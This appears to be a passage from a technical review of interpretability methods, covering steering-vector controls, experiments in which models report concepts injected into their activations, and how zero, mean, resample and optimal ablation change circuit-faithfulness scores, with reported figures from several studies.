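### When other steering vectors work too

The last control in the table tests whether an effect is specific to one steering vector. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) steered Qwen to put verbs into the past tense. The steering vector achieved 54% of the gain they got by replacing the activations in all the remaining layers with those from a prompt that properly demonstrated the task. But Qwen also responded to several other structured vectors of the same length. Llama, which they steered to translate English into Spanish, responded selectively to the vector for its task.

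The vectors were also 77 times as long as the median natural difference between the two kinds of prompt in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. At natural size they had almost no effect, so their success at full size doesn't show that they recreated the state in which the model normally performs the task.

Shih and colleagues also give an example of better evidence. They trained a model to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. Then they edited the internal representation of one written state without changing the text. The model applied the next move to the edited state 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same dimensionality. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match, so the edit wasn't merely promoting one answer.

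### An audit of 17 models

Even a genuine effect can give a misleading picture if researchers measure it differently in different models. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, examined steering in 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. Their audit sets four requirements:

- Researchers should choose settings such as the layer and strength on one set of data and test them on another.
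- They should scale each push to the length of the activation it changes.
- The vector for a target concept, such as Paris, should favour words for that concept over words for a control concept, such as Tokyo. The control concept's vector should do the reverse, and random vectors should do neither.
- They should compare the scores with those for shuffled labels or made-up concepts and report confidence intervals.

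To meet the second requirement, Wu and colleagues scaled the vector $d$ to length 1 and used

$$h' = h + c\,\lVert h\rVert\,\hat d, \qquad \hat d = \frac{d}{\lVert d\rVert}$$

so that $c = 0.5$ always means a push half as long as the activation. Papers often report strength in raw units instead, and a fixed raw strength can mean very different things. In the Qwen3 models, the unscaled vector's length ranged from 12% to 27% of the activation's, with no clear relation to model size.

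The steering effect grew by 0.31 per doubling of model size (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.73) when pushes were scaled, settings were chosen on separate concepts, and the measure was the contrast between target and control words. There may be a moderate trend, but the data don't establish one. Steering had seemed to work increasingly well from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, like an ability that emerges with size, when pushes were in raw units, the layer was fixed, and the measure was the probability of the target's first token.

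Wu and colleagues say that correcting any one of the three choices removes the trend, but that is a generous reading of the result for the measure. When they used the contrast as the measure but kept raw units and a fixed layer, the slope was 0.22, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.62 that only just includes zero.

The effect of direction itself survived at every size. In the five Qwen3 models up to 14 billion parameters, steering shifted the difference in log-probability between target and control words by 6.9 to 17.2 on average, and every interval lay above zero. The larger models gave these results:

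| Model | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 5.5 | 4.5 to 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 22.9 | 18.5 to 27.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 4.9 | 2.7 to 7.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.5 | 3.0 to 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.1 | 6.0 to 8.3 |

The audit's random control is weak because it used only five directions. By the formula from Méloux and colleagues, five random vectors can't give a p-value below 1/6, however weak their effects are. The reversal test is stronger evidence against a generic push, since the Tokyo vector comes from the same procedure as the Paris vector. It is less clear what the vectors represent. Many of the sentences used to make the Paris vector name the city, and the test counts words such as *Paris* and *French*, so the vector may partly just promote those words. Wu and colleagues suggest leaving the names out in future tests. They also acknowledge that pushes of equal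 scaled size may have different functional effects in different models.

### Random sets of features

Some interventions change hundreds of features at once, so a single random vector isn't a suitable control. An attribution graph maps which internal features contribute to a model's answer. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) sorted the features in Gemma 2 2B graphs into groups with labels such as "Texas" and "capital". To test the labels, they suppressed the groups for one item and amplified those for another. For example, with a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, swapping in the features for a Minnesota city should make the model answer Saint Paul.

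Each random set had the same number of features in each layer as the labelled set, but came from outside all the labelled groups. The table shows how often the target answer appeared:

| Subject | Labelled features | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| US state capitals | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Authors of books | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founders of companies | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| Painters | 18.9% | 1.1% |

For the state capitals, Birardi and Paulo also tried the most influential features in the graph, regardless of label, up to the same total influence. This succeeded in 4.2% of cases, so the labelled features didn't work merely because they were influential.

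In three of the four subjects, the random sets suppressed the original answer more than the labelled sets did. If the researchers had counted only how often the original answer disappeared, they would have concluded that the labels were worthless. However, some of the labelled sets consist of features that directly promote the answer word, such as "Say (Austin)", so a successful swap with those sets doesn't show that the model works out the state before the capital.

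### Vectors that follow the model's own preference

A steering vector can beat random controls and still not mean what its label says. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, argue that vectors for correctness, safety and social bias in question answering largely track which answer the model already finds likely. They define an answer's basin $B_q(a)$ as all the continuations of question $q$ that lead to answer $a$, and its mass as their total probability:

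$$m_q(a) = \sum_{y \in B_q(a)} P(y \mid q)$$

When a model is usually right, it usually assigns more probability to correct answers than to wrong ones. A vector built from correct-minus-wrong differences may then point towards likely answers, whether or not they are correct.

To separate the two possibilities, Yu and colleagues applied a fixed vector to questions on which the model initially preferred the correct answer and to questions on which it preferred a wrong one. In Gemma 3 4B, on a test of social bias and a test of safety, the vector favoured the answer the model already preferred, whether it was correct or wrong.

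This is easy to miss. Suppose steering squares the odds between two answers, so that an answer with a probability of 70% rises to 84%, and the model gives 70% to the correct answer on four-fifths of the questions and 70% to the wrong answer on the rest. Steering would then raise the average probability of a correct answer from 62% to 71%, which would look like a success for a "correctness" vector, but it would also make the model more confident in its mistakes.

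Probes showed a similar pattern. Yu and colleagues trained some probes only on pairs of wrong answers, with the more likely one as the positive example. For Qwen2.5-7B, these probes picked the correct answer to 78% of science questions, compared with 50% for a baseline that chose the answer text with the highest average log-probability. They trained other probes on correct and wrong answers, but only for questions where the model gave the wrong answer a higher probability. These did worse than the baseline in all twelve combinations of model and dataset.

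The paper's subtitle, *We Are Not Probing or Steering Concepts*, goes further than these results support, because the steering reversal comes from one model and two datasets with fixed lists of answers, and a model could represent correctness as well as likelihood. The hypothesis may still help explain why steering so often backfires. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) cites earlier work in which steering vectors had the opposite of the intended effect on 30 to 50% of inputs, and found that on three of four tasks its own vectors pointed the wrong way at most layers. It attributes this fragility to a few directions in which the model is extremely sensitive. Researchers could test Yu and colleagues' explanation by splitting their questions according to the model's initial preference, which a comparison with random vectors doesn't do.

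## Whether a model that reports an injected concept detects its content

Some researchers steer a model with the vector for a concept and then ask it whether it notices anything unusual. If the model answers that it detects a thought about bread, it may have read its own activations without a probe or a lens. But steering with the bread vector also makes the word "bread" more likely in any answer, so the report may be an ordinary steering effect.

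A model's report of an injected concept can support claims of different strength. The model may have detected only that something was wrong. It may have responded specifically to concept-like directions, so that a perturbation of the same size in another kind of direction would have had no effect. Or it may have identified the injected concept. Much of the disagreement comes from experiments that test one of these claims but seem to settle another.

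### Lindsey's experiment

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their activations. To get the vector for a word such as "bread", he recorded the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for other words. He then added a multiple of this vector to the residual stream, from just before the question to the end of the reply, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought and what it was about.

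A second model judged the replies. It counted a reply as a success if it was coherent, claimed a detection, and then named the right concept. The claim had to come first because a model that had already written "bread" for no apparent reason could infer the injection from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. None of the production models claimed a detection in 100 trials without an injection.

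Lindsey also injected the same vectors before unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater. The share of "yes" answers didn't rise. In another version, he invited the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so it could mention the injected concept without claiming to detect it. It still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.

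Most trials failed. In one, after an injection of *ocean*, the model wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The vector clearly influenced the text, but the model didn't report the injection.

### Whether the push only makes "yes" more likely

The control with unrelated questions gave the opposite result on Llama 3.1 8B. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, injected a vector into one sentence of the prompt, asked whether the model had detected a thought there, and measured how much the score for "YES" rose relative to "NO". By this measure, detection accuracy reached 97.3% at the earliest layer and highest strength. But the same injections raised "YES" by 3.22 on factual questions whose answer is no, and by 3.19 on the question about injection. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two increases had a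 correlation of 0.999 and differed by 0.01 on average.

Even without this control, the 97.3% is less impressive than it sounds, because the model started with a preference of 3.96 for "NO". A rise of 3.19 would still leave it favoring "NO" on average. Lindsey, by contrast, counted only explicit claims of detection.

The choice of measure also affects the control. Let $z$ be the score of "yes" minus the score of "no". If these are the only two answers, then

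$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose an injection adds 3 to $z$ on every question. A 2% chance of claiming an injection would then rise to 29%, but a 0.01% chance of answering that humans can breathe underwater would rise to only 0.2%. A researcher who counted answers would see a large effect on the first question and none on the second, although $z$ rose by the same amount on both. A true false-alarm rate of 2% would produce no false alarms in 100 trials about 13% of the time, so Lindsey's figures alone don't rule out this scenario.

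The evidence against a general shift towards "yes" is better in larger models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They used the logit lens to track the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" inside the network. Even when the model denied an injection, this ratio was often 10 to 1,000 times higher in the middle layers than it was without an injection. On simple questions whose answer is no, injections left the ratio at or below its usual value in most layers. Different starting probabilities can't explain this difference, because the ratio measures the odds directly.

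But Lederman and Mahowald also found that the steered model fails control questions much more often when they are worded like the injection prompt. They told Qwen that they might give it the sensation of having hands, then asked whether it could feel any. At one of the settings where detection worked best, the steered model answered yes 29% of the time. It also answered yes in 16.3% of coherent trials when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. The model claimed a real injection more often, 30 to 60% of the time, so the wording seems to explain only part of the effect.

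In one control, Lederman and Mahowald showed the steered model a transcript and asked whether another model had received an injection. At many layers, it answered yes about as often as it did when asked about itself. At some early layers, it answered yes much less often about the other model, and in an earlier version of the paper they took this gap as evidence that the model has direct access to its own states. But the prompt about the other model was longer. When they asked the model about itself in a similarly long prompt, it also reported few injections at those layers. When they asked about another model in a short prompt, the "yes" rate rose sharply, though it often stayed below the rate for the model itself. They still see some support for direct access but are less confident in it.

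### Whether any push would do

Replacing the question shows whether the effect is specific to questions about injection, and replacing the vector shows whether the direction matters. A concept vector could make the model more likely to answer "yes" to every question while random vectors did nothing. The effect would then depend on the vector's direction but would not be specific to questions about injection.

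In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected a vector only while the model processed the first turn of a conversation and removed it before asking the model about it. Averaged over 16 prompts, concept vectors raised the probability of a "yes" answer by 21.1 percentage points, while random noise of the same length raised it by 0.24. The noise had a sizeable effect with only one prompt (10.9 points, compared with 45.1 for concepts).

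The question test gave a less clear result. Responses to questions with an obvious answer shifted by less than 0.2 points, but responses to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points. With several prompts, responses to these commonly missed questions shifted more than responses to the question about injection.

A localisation task avoids the problem with "yes". Hahami and colleagues injected a vector into one of ten sentences and asked the model for that sentence's number. A general shift towards "yes" can't help a model choose between ten numbers. Llama 3.1 8B, which had failed their question test, was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, but it succeeded only when the vector was injected in the first few layers.

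*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* combined localisation with random directions. The researchers injected a vector at one of ten words, and the model had to give the word's position or answer "none". The table shows percentages for prompts that number the words from 0 to 9:

| Model | Right position, concept vector | Right position, random direction | Any position, random direction | Any position, no injection |
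|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 48.3 | 0.8 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.6 | 6.7 | 24.9 | 30.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.2 | 0.0 | 4.6 | 6.7 |

Injecting random directions didn't make the models more likely to report any position. When the researchers replaced one of the words with another and injected nothing, the models found the replacement at most 11% of the time, so they weren't just spotting an odd word.

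The comparison is biased towards the concept vectors, though. The researchers searched the vocabulary for the 300 concepts that each model localised best, and tested only concepts from that group. They also tuned the layer and strength on concept vectors, and didn't screen the random directions. The table therefore shows that some concept directions are very easy to localise, but it is weak evidence about a typical one. Random directions are also an easy control to beat, as in other steering experiments.

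A direction may not need a meaning to trigger a detection. Lindsey found that the negatives of his concept vectors triggered detections about as well as the originals at a suitable strength, although the negative of the *bread* vector has no obvious meaning. Random vectors had to be longer and triggered detections in 9 of 100 trials. In both cases, the words the model reported had no discernible pattern.

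### How a push becomes a "yes"

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how Gemma 3 27B detects an injection. Late in the network, features that they call gates promote the answer "no". The gates tend to be most active without an injection and less active after an injection in either direction. Earlier layers contain hundreds of thousands of "evidence carriers", each of which responds weakly to certain directions and suppresses the gates. In runs with an injection, resetting the strongest gates to the values they have without one cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' values from runs with an injection into runs without one produced detections in up to 25.1% of trials.

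Across 500 concepts, detection rates ranged from 0% for *silk* to 100% for *garlic*. Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these all act on a common set of gates, so detection can depend heavily on the concept without the "yes" indicating which concept was injected.

The circuit is also evidence against the simplest version of the "yes" explanation, in which some concept vectors point in a direction that promotes "yes". Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts with high detection rates and subtracted one vector from the other. In 23.3% of pairs, both the difference and its opposite triggered detection, which could not happen if detection depended only on that direction. Resetting the features that most directly promote "yes" had no meaningful effect.

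However, many of the gate features respond to negative answers in general. Suppressing them might also make the model less likely to answer "no" to other questions, so the control that uses unrelated questions is still needed even with the circuit identified.

### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments look similar but differ in almost every detail that could affect the result:

| Experiment | Model | Where the vector is present | What counts as detection |
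|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | Question and reply | A claim of detection, then the right concept |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B, Llama 3.1 405B | Question and reply | A coherent claim, with naming scored separately |
| Hahami and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | One sentence of the prompt | A rise in "YES" relative to "NO" |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | First turn only | A rise in the probability of "yes" |
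| *A mechanistic study* | Three models, 4 to 12 billion parameters | One word | The right position out of ten |

Some of the disagreement probably reflects real differences between models. A general shift towards "yes" explains the yes-or-no results in Llama 3.1 8B, and Macar and colleagues mention that Victor Godet found a similar shift in Mistral 22B. But a general shift doesn't fully explain the results in the much larger models that Lederman and Mahowald tested.

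How well a model detects injections depends on its training as well as its size. Before it was trained as an assistant, Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect a concept in 42.3% of trials without an injection, at least as often as in trials with one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, false alarms fell to nearly zero only after preference training, in which the model learns to prefer one response over another. Some assistants also seem to have learned to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction associated with refusals in Gemma, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

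The prompt can matter just as much. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that an injection raised the probability of "yes" in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only from 0.2% to 0.3% by default. When the prompt included a text arguing that language models can introspect, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. The best accuracy, 84%, came from a vaguer question preceded by meaningless Latin filler. In Llama 3.3 70B, the text about introspection raised the false-alarm rate to 97%. Even a low false-alarm rate can depend on trivial details of the prompt. Macar and colleagues observed no false alarms with trial numbers from 1 to 10, but labelling the trial "Trial 30" reliably made Gemma report a thought about apples.

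Injection strengths aren't comparable across papers. Hahami and colleagues scaled each vector to length 1, so a strength of 5 means adding a vector of length 5. For Macar and colleagues, a strength of 4 means adding four times a vector whose average length is 4,664. *A mechanistic study* added vectors three to six times as long as the activation itself, which is far from anything a model would encounter in normal use.

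### Naming the concept

The evidence that models identify an injected concept is weaker than the evidence that they detect something. Lederman and Mahowald found that Qwen3-235B's detection rate reached 53.9% at the best layer, but the model named the right concept in at most 13.9% of trials at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". "Apple" was also the most common wrong guess in Llama 3.1 405B, at 21.3%.

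Qwen may treat "apple" as a default word, since it answers "apple" 97% of the time when asked to name a word. This doesn't explain the result for Llama, which almost never gives that answer.

Lederman and Mahowald argue that a model with access to the injected concept's content would make related mistakes, such as guessing "cake" for *bread*. But their scoring makes such mistakes hard to find. They told the grading model to accept any answer in the same "semantic neighborhood" as correct, so only clearly unrelated guesses could count as wrong. The very large share of "apple" guesses is still good evidence that the model often falls back on a default answer.

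Their other experiments separate detection from naming more directly. When they put the concept word in the model's earlier reply, correct naming in Qwen rose by up to 17.7 points and detection by up to 11.4. When they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, detection hardly changed, but at later layers the model mentioned the concept much less often. Wrong guesses typically appeared about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones took 15 to 43, depending on the layer. One would expect this if the model first detects something unusual and the continued injection then gradually steers it towards the right word.

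Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have the best evidence that information about the concept remains available. After removing the vector, they gave the model a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and asked which one they had injected. Because the answer was a number, a tendency to produce the word "bread" wouldn't help the model choose correctly. They read the answer from a layer near the end of the network and ignored the option "no injection". With the text about introspection, the right concept received 30% of the probability on average, compared with the 11% expected from guessing. Most of this came from *programming* and *truth*, which the model also chose often when they had injected something else. It almost never identified *cats* or *bread*.

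Lederman and Mahowald reply that such a test shows only that the effects of steering persist, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that it doesn't show that the model monitors its own states. Their results also include the opposite case, naming without detection: the model identified concepts best on a prompt where its yes-or-no answers were no better than chance.

### Injected activations and strange prompts

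In Lindsey's design, every injection also makes the model's state unusual, so a model that reports an injection may be detecting the unusual state rather than an intervention in its activations. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials with no injection, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported an injection on these trials, though they had rarely raised false alarms on ordinary ones. When the models could also answer that someone had manipulated the text, Llama still mostly chose an injection, and Qwen mostly chose no intervention.

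Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may only be sensitive to irregularities in general. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues point out that a strange prompt changes the activations too, so a model could have access to its state but be confused about the cause. The results with random directions in *A mechanistic study* are evidence against a detector that responds to every large disturbance. A detector of unusual content would fit both results, since an obsessive prompt and a concept vector both make a topic prominent for no good reason, while a random direction does not.

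### Predicting labels from a model's own activations

Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models predict a label derived from their own activations. In 2025, Ji-An and colleagues trained a probe on a model's activations for sentences about acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, and labelled the sentences by the probe's output. They then showed the model some of the labelled sentences and asked it to label new ones. Its success seemed to show that it could monitor the direction the probe had found.

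But a model can also do this by identifying which sentences describe bad behaviour. Singh and colleagues shuffled the original labels before training the probe, so the new probe's direction was arbitrary and unrelated to ethics. The models' accuracy fell to near the majority baseline, the score for always giving the more common label. For labels based on the main directions of variation in the activations, a simple classifier that used only the input embeddings did at least as well as the models.

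The results with shuffled labels show that the original success doesn't require access to activations, but they don't rule out such access, since an arbitrary direction may be too hard to learn from a limited number of examples.

A similar problem affects work by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues on conflicting beliefs. They gave models false statements, such as that the capital of France is Rome, measured how strongly the activations favoured the true or the false answer, and asked the models to predict which of three classes this strength fell into. The models were right 42 to 54% of the time. Classifiers that saw only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and had no information about the conflict were right 48 to 57% of the time. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers relied on simple properties such as how common the names are. The comparison isn't quite even,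 because the classifiers' training examples came from half of a set of 900, while the models saw only 30 examples.

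## What mean ablation removes and what it leaves in place

Steering and concept injection add something to a model's activations. Ablation instead removes the output of a component, such as an attention head, and puts something else in its place. The choice of replacement determines whether the measured effect includes generic structure.

### Four kinds of replacement

Write $A(x)$ for the component's output on prompt $x$, and $M(x;a)$ for the model's output when a researcher overwrites $A(x)$ with $a$. The main choices for $a$ are

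$$a_{\text{zero}} = 0, \qquad a_{\text{mean}} = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D}\,[A(x')], \qquad a_{\text{resample}} = A(x') \;\text{ for a random } x'\sim D$$

$$a_{\text{opt}} = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\;\mathcal{L}\big(M(x;a),\,M(x)\big)$$

where $D$ is a reference dataset and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the ablated model's output is from the original. Mean ablation uses the component's average output, and resampling uses its output on another prompt. Optimal ablation, a proposal by Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, uses whichever constant does the least damage.

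Any output is the sum of its mean over the reference prompts and a deviation that varies with the prompt, $A(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$. Mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$, while zero ablation also removes $\mu$.

Suppose a head adds 3 to a token's score on every prompt, plus or minus 0.5. On half of the prompts it adds 3.5, and on the other half 2.5. The table shows how each ablation changes the score:

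| Ablation | Replacement | Change where the head adds 3.5 | Change where it adds 2.5 | Average change | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −3.5 | −2.5 | −3 | 9.25 |
| Mean | 3 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Resample | 3.5 or 2.5 | 0 or −1 | 0 or +1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Optimal (for squared error) | 3 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

The head looks important under zero ablation and almost irrelevant under mean ablation. Both results are correct, because the head contributes a lot but little of its contribution depends on the prompt. The average change under mean ablation is 0 because the increases and decreases cancel, so the prompt-specific part has to be measured from the changes on individual prompts. If the head's contribution has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared change is $\mu^2+\sigma^2$ for zero ablation, $\sigma^2$ for mean ablation and $2\sigma^2$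 for resampling.

Massive activations are an extreme case, since zeroing four of them ruined LLaMA2-7B while fixing them at their averages did no harm. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes a less obvious one. Qwen3-0.6B answered ten two-option questions about capital cities, and Yavuz selected 12 neurons for each question. Zeroing them reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. The neurons also had similar effects on reworded questions. But replacing their values with averages, or with values from other questions, changed almost nothing. Their typical size was 2.53, and they typically deviated from their mean on the other questions by only 0.12. The model relies on these neurons to answer, but there is no sign that they carry information about Paris or Stockholm. This is a pilot study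 of ten questions on one small model, although ten further questions gave the same pattern.

### The reference dataset decides what counts as generic

Mean ablation became well known through *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They found a circuit of 26 attention heads that produces this answer in roughly three steps. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

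"Interpretability in the Wild" tested its circuit by ablating every head outside it. The paper replaced each head's output with an average instead of zero, which it considered arbitrary because later layers may rely on the head's average output. The averages came from prompts with the same templates but three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". Each template was averaged separately, because the word at a given position may be a verb in one template and a conjunction in another.

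| Replacement for the ablated heads' output | What remains | What the ablation removes |
|---|---|---|
| Average over two-name prompts with the same template | Grammar, the fact that a name comes next, the fact that one name appears twice | Which names they are |
| Average over three-name prompts with the same template | Grammar, the fact that a name comes next | Which names they are, and the repetition |
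| Zero | Nothing | Everything |

Wang and colleagues chose not to average over two-name prompts because the repetition of a name is a clue to the answer. The ablated heads would have kept supplying that clue, so the circuit's measured performance would have depended partly on heads outside it.

Averaging over all templates together, rather than within each one, would have removed more. If a head adds 3 on average in one template and 1 in another, the pooled average is 2, so the ablation also erases the difference between the templates. That difference counts as generic if the researcher only wants to explain how the model picks the name, but not if they want to explain how it handles the template.

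With the three-name averages, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's preference for the right name over the wrong one, but this doesn't mean that Wang and colleagues had found every relevant part of the model. When they ablated all the heads that normally copy the name to the output, performance fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. In the worst case, the gap between the two was 87% of the original preference.

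### How much the type of ablation matters

The circuit's score of 87% depends heavily on how one measures it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with other reasonable methods. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, but the difference was statistically significant only when they ablated whole heads. Ablating individual connections between components gave much higher scores than ablating whole heads, and the score rose steadily with the number of prompts in the average. The version that best matched the original hypothesis had a median score well above 100%, which means the circuit gave the right name a larger advantage than the full model did.

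Averages also hid large differences between prompts. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers scored tens of thousands of percent. So a circuit can match the model on average because its errors on different prompts cancel out.

There may be no single correct choice of ablation because, as Miller and colleagues conclude, "the ablation partly determines the task". They show this with a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a program, so its true algorithm was known. One connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The connection belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, because the model fails without positions, but not under resampling, because another input supplies the same positions. Three automated methods had seemed to fail on this model only because researchers had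 used resampling to search for the circuit and zero ablation to define it. When both used resampling, all three methods found the circuit perfectly.

More recent experiments confirm that results can depend on the ablation method. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found circuits for completing Python documentation by replacing activations with those from an altered prompt. Under mean ablation, some of these circuits scored 0.00 on Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, while one for Llama 3.2 1B still scored 0.92. The choice of ablation doesn't always matter. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), ablating the heads that let a model pick up off-by-one addition from examples made it return to ordinary addition every time, whether the ablation used zeros, averages or values specific to each problem.

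Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked whether the usual scores even pick the better of two circuits. They took published circuits and exchanged some of their parts for others, always keeping the size the same. They then looked for misrankings, meaning pairs in which the circuit with the better score reproduced the model's answers less well on new prompts. The table shows how often this happened when neither circuit was the published one:

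| Task | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Later year ("from 1973 to 19…") | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

The comparison favours resampling, because Geng and colleagues also used resampling to decide which circuit reproduced the answers better. The more telling result is that, even by this standard, resampling misranked 13 to 24% of pairs of circuits found by four automated search methods.

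### When the average is an unnatural input

A component's average output may be a value that it never produces. Suppose a head outputs 1 and −1 equally often, and a later layer uses only the square of that number. The square is 1 on every prompt, so the head's variation has no effect on the model. But the head's mean is 0, so mean ablation gives the later layer a value it would never otherwise receive. The model may then fail, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that it needed the prompt-specific part. Resampling the head's output from another prompt avoids this mistake, since the square is still 1.

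This is the main argument for resampling, but resampling can combine values that are natural individually but not together. If one head outputs "Mary" and a researcher makes another output "Gary", later layers receive contradictory information. Li and Janson call this spoofing, and they distinguish it from deletion, the loss of information about the prompt. Researchers studying how much a component contributes usually want to measure only deletion.

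Optimal ablation is meant to separate the damage from losing a component's information from the damage caused by spoofing, where the replacement value misleads the rest of the model. It replaces the component's output with the constant that does the least damage on average. No other replacement that ignores the prompt can do less, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants and can't beat the best constant in it. The optimal constant also gives the model no information about the prompt, so any extra damage from the other methods must come from spoofing.

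For the median component of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, optimal ablation caused 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. So most of the damage that the usual methods measure on this task does not come from lost information. Resampling also appears to do nearly twice as much damage as mean ablation, close to the factor of two in the squared-error formulas above.

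The same pattern held for whole circuits. With 1,000 connections, the best circuit under optimal ablation had 62% less error than the best one under mean ablation, and 88% less than under resampling. The circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand also compared better with other circuits under optimal ablation, where the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less error. Under the other methods, even smaller circuits had 84 to 85% less error than the hand-found one.

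However, an optimal constant can still contain information about the task. Li and Janson train it on the task's own prompts, so it can preserve anything those prompts have in common, such as the need for a name, perhaps better than the mean does. Ablating with this constant is therefore a good way to isolate what varies between prompts, but a poor way to find which components carry the information that a name is due.

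*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) also defends mean ablation, arguing that unnatural activations should hurt a circuit much more often than they help it, so a circuit that works under mean ablation probably deserves its score. This seems reasonable when the aim is to show that a circuit is sufficient, but not when a researcher ablates a component to show that the model needs it, because unnatural activations then exaggerate the component's importance. The paper also concedes that one part of causal scrubbing, a stricter test based on resampling, was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

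Geng and colleagues have some direct evidence that unnatural surroundings distort scores. When they restored some of the signals that the ablation had replaced, 96 of 100 persistent misrankings reversed. They selected both the pairs and the signals, so the result shows that altered surroundings can cause misrankings, but not how often they do.

### Circuits against random circuits

A good score means little if a random part of the model would do as well. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six published circuits, two of them from compiled transformers. They began with three strict tests:

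- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should be equally likely to outperform each other on a random prompt.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the rest of the model's performance should be unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing one from a random path that the researchers have added to the circuit.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
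|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated pattern) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Their easier test compares a circuit with 100 random ones, which they built from random paths through the model. The null hypothesis is that the circuit is more faithful to the model than a random circuit less than 90% of the time. If it beats $t$ of the 100, the p-value is

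$$p = \sum_{k=t}^{100}\binom{100}{k}\,0.9^{k}\,0.1^{100-k}$$

which falls below 0.05 when $t$ is at least 96. All four circuits from trained models easily beat random circuits of their own size. The indirect-object and later-year circuits even beat random circuits with 90% of the full model's connections, and the other two beat random circuits with 30%.

Beating a random 90% of a model is less impressive than it sounds, because a selection that includes each connection with a probability of 0.9 will nearly always lack part of the circuit. If the circuit has 100 connections, the selection includes all of them only about once in 38,000 tries. The result also doesn't mean that every part of the published circuit matters. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the indirect-object circuit, and about half from the later-year circuit, with little loss of faithfulness.

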